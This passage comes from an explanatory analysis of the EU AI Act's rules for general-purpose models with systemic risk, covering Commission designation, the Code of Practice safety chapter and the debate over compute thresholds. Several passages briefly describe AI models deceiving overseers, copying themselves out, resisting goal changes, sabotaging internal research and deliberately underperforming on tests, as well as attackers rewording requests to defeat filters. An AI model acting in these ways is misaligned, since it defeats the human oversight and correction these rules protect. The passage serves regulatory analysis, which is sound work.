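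The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it. The duties then apply from the moment the model had high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can fine the provider for not notifying it.

Designation matters most for models that may be dangerous but used relatively little compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines one such case, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. A user gives ESM3 partial information about a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, so researchers can use it to design new proteins. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The company offers the 7-billion and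 98-billion-parameter versions only through its own interface, with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues want the systemic-risk duties to apply because the provider would have to assess whether ESM3 could help someone develop a biological weapon, and might have to restrict access. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and untested, and that their scheme combines obstacles such as obtaining materials and a laboratory into one step. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world danger. This is weak evidence for a decision that the provider could challenge in court, though it may justify asking for tests.

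Training ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the amount that triggers the presumption of systemic risk, so it could enter the upper tier only by designation under the criteria in Annex XIII. The annex mentions biological sequences as an example of a specialised input or output, and peer-reviewed work describes ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design. Qureshi and colleagues take the mention of biological sequences as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. That is plausible, but lawmakers may not have meant to include specialised biology models, since a general language model that can also read DNA would meet the same criterion.

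The main obstacle is that the Commission can designate only a model that is already general-purpose. ESM3 performs many tasks, including generating protein sequences, predicting structures and describing functions, but all of them concern proteins. The Act does not define "significant generality". One of its recitals, on models with at least a billion parameters, supports including ESM3, but another lists text, audio, images and video as the typical outputs of a general-purpose model. ESM3 also fails the Commission's 10^23 test, because it generates neither language nor pictures. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

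The European Commission could still designate ESM3 without rewriting the guidelines, because a model that fails their test can count as general-purpose. But it would have to argue that performing a wide range of tasks within biology is enough to make a model general-purpose, which would be hard to reconcile with its exclusion of specialised music and weather models.

Even if ESM3 were general-purpose, the Commission would have to find its capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models before classifying it as posing systemic risk. ESM3 cannot write a contract or a computer program, so the Commission would have to rely on its impact, or on exceptional ability in one dangerous field.

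Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest version used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, on 771 billion tokens. But that version has 1.4 billion parameters, for which the Commission's formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass through the data. The reported figure is much closer to the formula's result for the 98-billion-parameter version, about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and that model may well have been trained on the data more than once, which would raise its total. The smallest version, which anyone can download, therefore probably falls below the 10^23 test too. This weakens the case for designating the version that worries Qureshi and colleagues most.

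The second problem is that the Act does not cover models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. EvolutionaryScale might invoke this exclusion because the smallest version is free for academic and research use, although the company offers other versions commercially.

Qureshi and colleagues prefer that the Commission designate ESM3 and also revise its guidelines, perhaps to cover models that perform a wide range of tasks within one specialised field. As a side effect, makers of similar biology models above 10^23 FLOP would also have to meet the baseline duties, including a copyright policy that has little to do with protein data.

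They also suggest amending Article 51, which would take longer but would address the risk more directly. The amendment could let the Commission designate a model under Annex XIII whether or not the model is general-purpose. Their other proposal is to use different laws, such as the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, which do not currently list biological AI models.

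### No public list and no new threshold

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline. By early December 2026 there was no sign that the Commission had published a list or designated any model, or that a provider had successfully argued that its model didn't belong in the upper tier.

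The Commission has information that it has not made public. Providers have had to notify it since August 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms that the AI Office has received information from them and discussed compliance with them. When the Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office must therefore have a working idea of which providers are in the upper tier, but Mondaq notes that the Commission has not publicly named the companies that received questions about safety.

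The 10^25 FLOP threshold has not changed, although Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission (2025) published six scientific reports on classifying general-purpose models, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities and a study of reach as a criterion. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, and that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The Commission had not committed to an update, and there has been no sign of an amendment since. It has explained that it could raise the threshold or add others. Raising the threshold would not automatically remove a model from the upper tier, because a model with high-impact capabilities belongs there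 regardless of its compute.

When a company fine-tunes someone else's model without knowing the original's training compute, a fallback threshold determines whether it becomes a provider. That threshold is a hundred times higher if the original is in the upper tier. Because there is no list of upper-tier models, the company has to ask the original provider which threshold applies.

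## What extra duties apply to models with systemic risk?

A provider whose model is in the upper tier keeps all its baseline duties, and Article 55 adds four more. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, which it must document;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
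- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change these duties. Under Section 2 of Annex XI, providers of models with systemic risk must also add to the technical documentation that every provider keeps for the authorities. They must describe in detail how they evaluated the model, including their criteria, metrics and results. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing and any adaptation of the model, such as fine-tuning, and explain how the software components around the model fit together.

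These duties take up about a page of the law, and Article 55 doesn't define "adequate" cybersecurity or specify which risks a provider may accept. Most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice.

### The safety framework

In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) turn the four duties into ten commitments. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

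Suppose a signatory plans to train a model using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It notifies the Commission on 1 March 2027 and hopes to release the model on 1 September.

The company must first adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it manages systemic risks across all its models. The framework sets out when the company will test a model during development, what levels of risk it distinguishes and what safeguards each level would require. It also includes an estimate of when the company will build a model that reaches a higher risk level than any of its existing ones.

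The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, so by 29 March, and at least two weeks before the release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. The company reviews the framework at least every 12 months after the release, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework no longer works or that staff are not following it.

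The framework also assigns responsibility within the company. Signatories can satisfy the Code by adopting a suggested structure in which a board committee oversees risk management and the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not also run research or products, monitors them. Banks similarly separate the chief risk officer from the traders. The structure's value depends on whether the monitoring executive can delay a launch, which the Code leaves to the company.

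### Choosing the risks to assess

The company next decides which systemic risks its model might pose. Four are always on the list, and Samwald and colleagues define them as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model makes it significantly easier for someone to develop, obtain or use such weapons or materials, or makes an attack or accident significantly worse.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
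- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment and concentration of power. But under the Act, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination will often not qualify, since much weaker models also discriminate. A signatory may therefore consider many risks but fully assess only four.

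For every risk on the final list, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario for cyber offence might be that a criminal group without expert programmers uses the model to break into a water utility. These scenarios determine how the company must test the model.

### Testing the model

Evaluation has to be at least "state of the art", which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever method upper-tier providers accept as the best at the time. A company therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one.

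Much of the chapter's advice on testing deals with the danger that a model looks safer than it is. Testers who only type simple questions into a chat window may miss what a determined attacker could get from the model, so the Code requires them to match the skills and resources of the people in the risk scenario. For the water utility, testers would have to give the model the coding tools a criminal group would use and reword their requests as persistently as the criminals would. They may also have to fine-tune the model. They should have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, since a refusal can hide an ability. They must also reduce the risk of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

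*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes to the form of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5% to 20%. A fixed list of questions can easily miss such failures.

Under the Code, testers should usually have at least 20 business days for each evaluation. They should also be qualified, for example with a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field. The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

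### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Before the release, the company must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, using risk tiers that it defines in its own framework. These tiers are separate from the AI Act's two tiers. For the four specified risks, the company's tiers must be measurable, describe what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached.

The company in the example might define three tiers for cyber offence. A tier 1 model can explain known attacks, a tier 2 model can break into a poorly defended network without human help, and a tier 3 model can do the same to a well-defended one. Its framework might allow general release at tier 2 only if filters block most requests for attacks, and forbid release at tier 3 until the company has stronger safeguards. If tests put the new model in tier 2, the company must still leave a safety margin,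 because its testers may have underestimated the model, the model may improve after the test, and users may find a way around the filters.

If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not proceed. It has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards as needed, and then repeat the assessment.

The obvious weakness is that each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk and, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out, judges for itself whether its model meets that standard. Two companies with identical test results could make opposite decisions about releasing their models, and both would be following the Code. A company whose model reaches its top risk tier can also add a higher tier and declare the old one acceptable, as long as it gives a justification.

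Levy and Perl make this criticism more broadly, arguing that no major framework for regulating AI, including the AI Act, states in numbers what risk is acceptable. In aviation, by contrast, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than 10^-9 per hour of operation. They propose that a public authority set a maximum failure rate and the conditions under which it applies. A statistical test would then give an upper limit on the actual failure rate, without access to the model's internals.

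This method does not fit the Code's four risks well, because it measures how a system copes with random disturbances and leaves out deliberate attacks, such as someone rewriting a request until a model helps to make a pathogen. Regulators could set a limit on the yearly probability of an AI-assisted biological attack, but it would be very hard to check whether a model met it.

The company must justify its tiers, explain each release decision in detail and show the AI Office the evidence, and the Office can challenge the reasoning. These duties limit the discretion that critics object to, but only as far as the Office can mount an effective challenge. The chapter's drafters urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. Levy and Perl are also right that choosing an acceptable level of risk is a value judgement, separate from the technical work of measuring risk. The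 Code currently leaves both to the company. The Commission could make part of that judgement itself without any new statistical method, for example by describing capabilities that no company may release without particular safeguards.

### Safeguards and security

The Code lets companies choose their safeguards against misuse. Its examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. The safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them, and the measures needed depend on how the company releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and improve its filters. If people can download the parameters, they can remove the filters and fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so the company must use safeguards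 that survive these changes or delay releasing the parameters.

The rules on cybersecurity are more concrete, since their main purpose is to stop people from stealing the model's parameters. The company must set a security goal that names the attackers it is defending against. At a minimum, these include insiders and a group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The Code counts AI models as possible insiders because a model might try to copy itself out of the company's systems. State-backed attackers are not part of the minimum, but the company must include them if it expects them.

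An appendix lists the security measures. The company must keep a register of every device and location that stores the parameters, encrypt them, check at least every six months who has access, and run background checks on staff who might get access. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment ends when the company makes the parameters public or securely deletes them. It also does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little.

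### The Model Report and outside evaluators

The company must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the release date. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. It contains the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that the Office can form its own view of the results. It also describes the safeguards, their limitations, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

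The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model, whereas medicines need authorisation before they are sold. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version at once. In the example, the model could be on sale from 1 September and the full report could arrive on 22 September. The procedure creates a record that the Office can use against a careless company.

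Both the company's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model. The outside evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially, and they need the same expertise, information and time as an internal team. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that outside audits before release were effective. These opinions support the drafters' choice to require outside testing, but the survey did not measure results.

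The Code allows two exceptions. The first is for a company that searched early but could not find qualified evaluators. The Code gives an open call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. If the tests take another 20 business days, the company in the example would have to publish its call by early July. A company that finds no qualified evaluators can go ahead, but it must treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

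The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. This makes sense for a small, cheap version of a model that has already been through the whole process. But the reference model may also be one that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, even if no outsider tested it. The company must have no reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable, which is a much weaker check than an evaluation. The exception matters less each year, because newer leading models score higher than those of 2025.

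### After the release

The company continues to monitor the model by collecting feedback from users, paying rewards to people who find flaws, or searching public forums for signs of misuse. It must also give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow its rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The similarly-safe exception also applies here.

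The company updates the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, for example if the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The company has to finish a new assessment before making available any change that undermines its earlier safety case, such as giving the model powerful new tools.

Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the type of harm:

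| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

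The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the deadline period. For example, a company might learn on 1 October that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network and that a patient died as a result. The first report is due by 6 October because of the breach, whereas the death alone would give the company until 11 October. If the attack also seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the report is due by 3 October.

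The first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company then updates the Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A company could avoid most reporting by not looking for incidents, so the Code requires signatories to check sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and users how to report problems. In the survey of 76 experts, 70% to 91% rated incident reporting and the sharing of security information as effective, making them among the most popular measures.

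The Code's list of reportable incidents is broader than the law's. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as a failure of an "AI system" that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. It does not mention stolen parameters or a model that copies itself out of a laboratory. A signatory to the Code must report either within five days, but a provider that has not signed could argue that nothing reportable had happened until somebody was harmed. The Code does not require separate reports of near misses, but a company reporting an actual incident must include any related near misses it has detected.

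### Before release and inside the company

It is less clear how far the duties apply before a model is on the market. Freshfields explains that the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its first large pre-training run, and the risk and security duties last throughout that life. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also dates the obligations from the start of pre-training. On this view, the company in the example has to protect its half-trained model from theft in the spring of 2027. Under the Code, it must also run lighter tests during development at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of compute.

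Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, yet Article 55 covers risks from "the development" of a model. One way to reconcile them is to read the Act as requiring a provider to account for the risks of development once it releases the model, even if the Act did not govern each step at the time. The Commission's interpretation gives more protection because it covers a theft that happens before the release, but it fits the words of Article 2(8) less well.

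The harder case is a model that a company uses only internally, for example to write software or to help develop the next model. The model might sabotage the company's research or copy itself outside the company, or an employee might steal it. These are among the harms that worry the Code's drafters most.

The duties fall on a provider that places its model on the EU market, and it is unclear whether a company that uses its model only internally has done this. The Act also covers AI systems that a company "puts into service" for its own use, but Apollo Research notes that Article 2 does not use this phrase for general-purpose models. This omission could support the argument that internal use is outside the rules.

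The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* contains an exemption for models used in purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise does not extend the exemption to models with systemic risk. It treats a provider that builds its own model into an AI system and puts that system into service as having placed the model on the market.

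The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the upper tier, but it rests only on a recital. It also has a geographical limit, because putting a system into service for one's own use means using it in the EU. If an American company used an unreleased model only at its offices in California, the Commission would have a weak basis for applying Article 55 until the company released the model in Europe. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids this problem by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

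The Code partly fills the gap for signatories. Its definition of "use" includes use by the company itself, and a company may continue to develop or use a model only while the risks are acceptable. But the company must complete a full assessment and a Model Report only when it places the model on the market. The AI Office might therefore learn little about a powerful unreleased model that staff have used for months. The Office may get some information indirectly, since the report on a released model has to describe how the company uses that model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

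### What companies have published

Several developers had safety frameworks before the Code existed. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the Code's rules on release decisions and internal responsibility with the published policies of eight companies. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions date from the spring of 2025, before the final Code, so any overlap with it reflects what these companies had already chosen to do. The other three are dated between July and September 2025.

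*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares in more detail the Code's safety measures with what leading companies had voluntarily committed to or were already doing. It uses the third draft of the Code, so a match in the report does not establish that a company meets the final text. In July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the finished chapter, as a minimum standard, might indicate the norms that will shape global expectations for the most advanced models.

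A template by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows roughly what a company would have to add. METR based it mainly on the Code's final chapter and wrote it so that developers can copy the wording, but warns that it may not fully meet the Code. Besides the usual parts on risks and safeguards, the template has sections on how the company decides that a risk is acceptable, when it may treat one model as similarly safe to another, and when it expects to reach higher risk tiers. The last section may be the hardest to write, because the company has to forecast its progress and explain its assumptions to a regulator.

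Comparisons of public documents can understate or overstate compliance. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, signatories send their full frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office through a secure platform. They have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company with a thin public framework may therefore have given the Office a thorough one. Companies may also fail to follow the frameworks they publish. The Office can check for both problems because signatories must keep records of their key decisions and provide them on request.

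## Is training compute the right place to draw the line?

Article 55 applies only to models in the upper tier, and in practice the 10^25 FLOP presumption decides which models those are. The negotiators could have drawn the line elsewhere. In *Drawing Lines*, published in November 2023 while the trilogue was deadlocked, Stanford CRFM's Rishi Bommasani compared four criteria: the resources that go into a model, its results in tests, its impact on society, and the size of its developer. European AI companies had proposed a fifth, whether the developer releases the model openly.

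A good dividing line would be measurable before release, since the developer has to assess the model by then. It would also track risk and make it hard for a developer to avoid the upper tier while releasing an equally dangerous model. None of the five possible lines does well on all three counts.

| Dividing line | Measurable before release? | Tracks risk? | Easy to evade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, usually before training starts | Loosely | Hard with a given method, easier as methods improve |
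| Tested capabilities | Only once the model exists | Most closely, but tests miss things | Fairly easy, by choosing weak tests |
| Reach or demonstrated impact | No | Well for harms that grow with use, badly for misuse by a few | Hard for a popular chatbot, but nobody can count the users of an open model |
| The developer's spending | Yes | Loosely | Depends on the accounting rules |
| Openness | Yes | Poorly, since openness helps and hurts | Easy without a strict definition |

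### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as an initial filter for deciding which models should get closer attention from developers and regulators. They argue that tests should then determine which safeguards each model needs.

Training compute has practical advantages as a threshold. A developer can calculate it easily, and early enough to protect the model from theft during training. It is also hard to manipulate, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. A cloud company could confirm the figure from its own records without learning how the model works.

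The price of compute also keeps small developers out of the upper tier. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting enough chips for 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff and experiments. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost to about $3.5 million by late 2026.

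Training compute is connected to risk through several steps, each of them loose. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which are regular relationships between a model's training compute and its prediction error. Models with lower error usually do better on useful tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they fail while many people rely on them. But a particular skill may appear suddenly even while prediction error falls smoothly, and the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

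Critics made similar points during the trilogue. Google argued in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* that compute reflects capability only if the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same. It imagined two models trained with equal compute, where only one developer checks its data and tests for safety. The two models would not be equally safe, but this is a weak objection because the threshold is meant to decide which developers must do those checks and tests. The European AI Forum claimed that FLOP had no correlation with capabilities, which goes too far. In the same month, Bas (2023), in *AI Act Trilogue*, cited research that found a strong correlation.

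A better objection, from Stanford CRFM, was that in 2023 nobody had shown that compute predicts how a model does on tests of risk or how it affects society. A single threshold high enough to single out the leading language models will also miss image generators, which need far less compute and had already contributed to the spread of AI-generated pornography. In mid-2025, Epoch AI still found no image generator trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

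Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers that draws on Hooker's essay, recommends thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting FLOP, and other ways of choosing which models to examine. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in where regulators set the threshold.

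Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role of a first filter. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer can argue that it is harmless, as the AI Act allows. But their reply does not address dangerous models that the filter misses, because nobody is required to look at them. How many it misses depends on how closely capability still follows compute. Heim and Koessler expected any change in that relationship to be gradual.

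### How the link has weakened

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had trained it to do so with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for successful answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that many people had expected a massive model trained with much more compute than GPT-4. Instead, o1 outperformed the other leading models in mathematics and software coding because of its training method. Google, DeepSeek and most other leading developers soon adopted the approach.

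**Reinforcement learning.** Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds to count only pre-training, because later training usually took about 1% as much compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20% of the total. The AI Act counts both, so its approach has held up better. But reinforcement learning can improve a model with much less compute than pre-training would need, so the total is now a less informative measure of capability. For example, a model that uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 1.75 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning has a total of 8.75 × 10^24. It stays in the lower tier even if it reasons far better than an older model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

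*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when progress no longer comes mainly from larger pre-training runs, regulators lose the ability to follow it by tracking scarce chips and energy, and to roughly predict what the next model will be able to do.

**Compute at the time of use.** A model like o1 usually does better if it has more time to work on a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. But someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute per question could probably not use most of it without a lot of further research.

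*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute to run it. The Commission's counting rules cover much of the first three but not the fourth. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. These figures are illustrative rather than measured.

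Regulators can't easily count inference compute toward the threshold because it varies by user. The same model could fall in the upper tier for a bank that pays for hours of reasoning and in the lower tier for a student who wants a quick answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests adding a second, lower threshold, but that would help only if regulators could tell which of the many models above it deserve attention.

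The exclusion for distillation widens the gap further. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a small model trained on a larger one's output could be nearly as capable while staying below 10^25 FLOP. The law firm adds that the AI Act might still cover the small model because of its capabilities. In practice, the Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

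**Small and efficient models.** According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's mini models were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Its list of models at or above that level, which runs to mid-2025, includes none from DeepSeek, although Epoch AI searched both American and Chinese leaderboards.

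Epoch AI's check on its own method also shows how efficient some Chinese models are. Epoch often has to estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, so it tested the method on models whose compute it already knew. DeepSeek-V2 used about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 4.6 × 10^24. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so neither case proves much alone. Still, a threshold cannot reliably separate models whose compute differs by only a factor of two or three, and it misses specialised models such as ESM3.

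Compute has also become harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that any counting rule has to answer, and the Commission's guidelines answer some of them, such as whether to include the compute used to generate synthetic data. Other cases remain difficult. A model that kept learning from its users after release would add compute with every parameter update and eventually cross any fixed threshold, even if it hardly improved. If a developer used an upper-tier model to discover a better architecture and then trained a small model with that architecture, the compute used for the discovery would probably not count toward the small model's total.

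*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records could already provide a partial check, but they would not cover developers that train models on their own machines.

Training compute still identifies the largest training projects, which is useful because the companies running them tend to lead the field. But falling below the threshold is no longer strong evidence that a model is far behind the leading ones.

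### Would capability tests work better?

Google wanted to assign models to tiers by their performance on benchmarks and other evaluations. Its paper compared these evaluations to crash tests, which reveal more about a car's safety than a factory inspection does. A voluntary code would list the tests, because any list in the law would soon be out of date.

Tests come closer than training compute to measuring what regulators care about. The AI Act is consistent with this in principle, since its legal criterion is high-impact capabilities and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. But Google also counted it as an advantage that tests reflect a model's safety features, and the Commission rightly disregards those features when it classifies a model.

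Google admitted that the tests were immature, and Stanford CRFM, which had built a well-known benchmark, said the same. Heim and Koessler explain why testing is hard. Testers can show that a model can do something, but they can hardly prove that it can't. A company that wants to stay in the lower tier can choose tests that suit it or train its model to score badly. A regulator may have to repeat the tests to check the results.

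A dividing line based on tests would also be circular, because every developer would have to test its model thoroughly to find out whether the rules required thorough testing. That would be a heavy burden for the small developers the lower tier is meant to spare, whereas they can work out their training compute in an afternoon.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a way to combine the two measures. It calls for international limits on large training runs and would keep compute as the trigger. Regulators would adjust the threshold when a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. If models matching those of 2023 needed only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, regulators could lower a threshold of 10^25 to that figure. A public body would need to run a few good tests but would not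 have to test every model. This would not solve the problem of compute used when a model is run, unless the testers also let the models reason at length.

### Reach and demonstrated impact

Stanford CRFM preferred to classify models by their demonstrated impact, because a model's effect on people is the reason to examine it closely. But most people use models through someone else's product, so a developer may not know how many users its model has, and developers of open models have no way to find out.

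Bommasani proposed requiring companies that register high-risk AI systems in the EU's public database to name the foundation models inside them. Regulators could then count how many high-risk systems depend on each model, and in how many areas, such as recruitment and education. They would learn little about misuse from this count, but they could see where a single flaw could spread widely. The method would work equally well for text and image models. Regulators would find the information useful even if they never used it to set a model's tier.

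Google objected that the number of users is a weak indicator of risk. A model used by a few people in critical jobs can have larger effects than one used by millions for trivial tasks. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound for the risks most central to the Code of Practice, since a criminal planning a cyberattack will look for a capable model regardless of how many people use it.

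The more serious weakness of drawing the line by impact is that impact builds up only after release, when people may already have downloaded the model's parameters and the developer can no longer change those copies. The negotiators sensibly made reach only one ground for designation, so the duties can apply before a model becomes popular.

### The developer's size or spending

Stanford CRFM firmly rejected drawing the line based on characteristics of the developer, such as its size. In 2023, some of the most influential models came from young companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which were small by conventional measures such as number of employees. A size test would have needlessly covered some much larger companies that built only narrow models as a minor part of their business.

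Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid much of this problem by proposing to measure instead what a company spends each year on AI research and development, or on compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop the most advanced systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Their measure would cover a start-up with billions to spend on AI but not a carmaker with a small AI team. California's 2025 law combines the two approaches by adding a revenue test to a compute threshold.

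The main argument for regulating whole companies is that many risks come from how a company behaves. An employee might steal the method behind a new model or sabotage the systems that keep it under control, and neither risk is tied to a particular released model. Company-wide rules would also cover models used only internally, which are hard to regulate under the AI Act. And they would end disputes over whether small models should be covered, since o3-mini, for example, would be covered because OpenAI made it.

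A spending test would miss a developer that builds a powerful model cheaply, just as a compute threshold may. A company could also avoid the test by moving spending to a subsidiary or booking it as ordinary cloud costs, so the rules would need to define spending carefully. Buyers of a large developer's simplest models would gain little if those models faced the same tests as its best one.

In the EU, this approach would also require changing the law, because the Act imposes duties for each model that a provider places on the market. Ball and Ramakrishnan write about the United States, where regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies, and they would keep some rules for models. The European Code of Practice already partly takes this approach, since its signatories write one safety framework for the whole company.

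### Open and closed models

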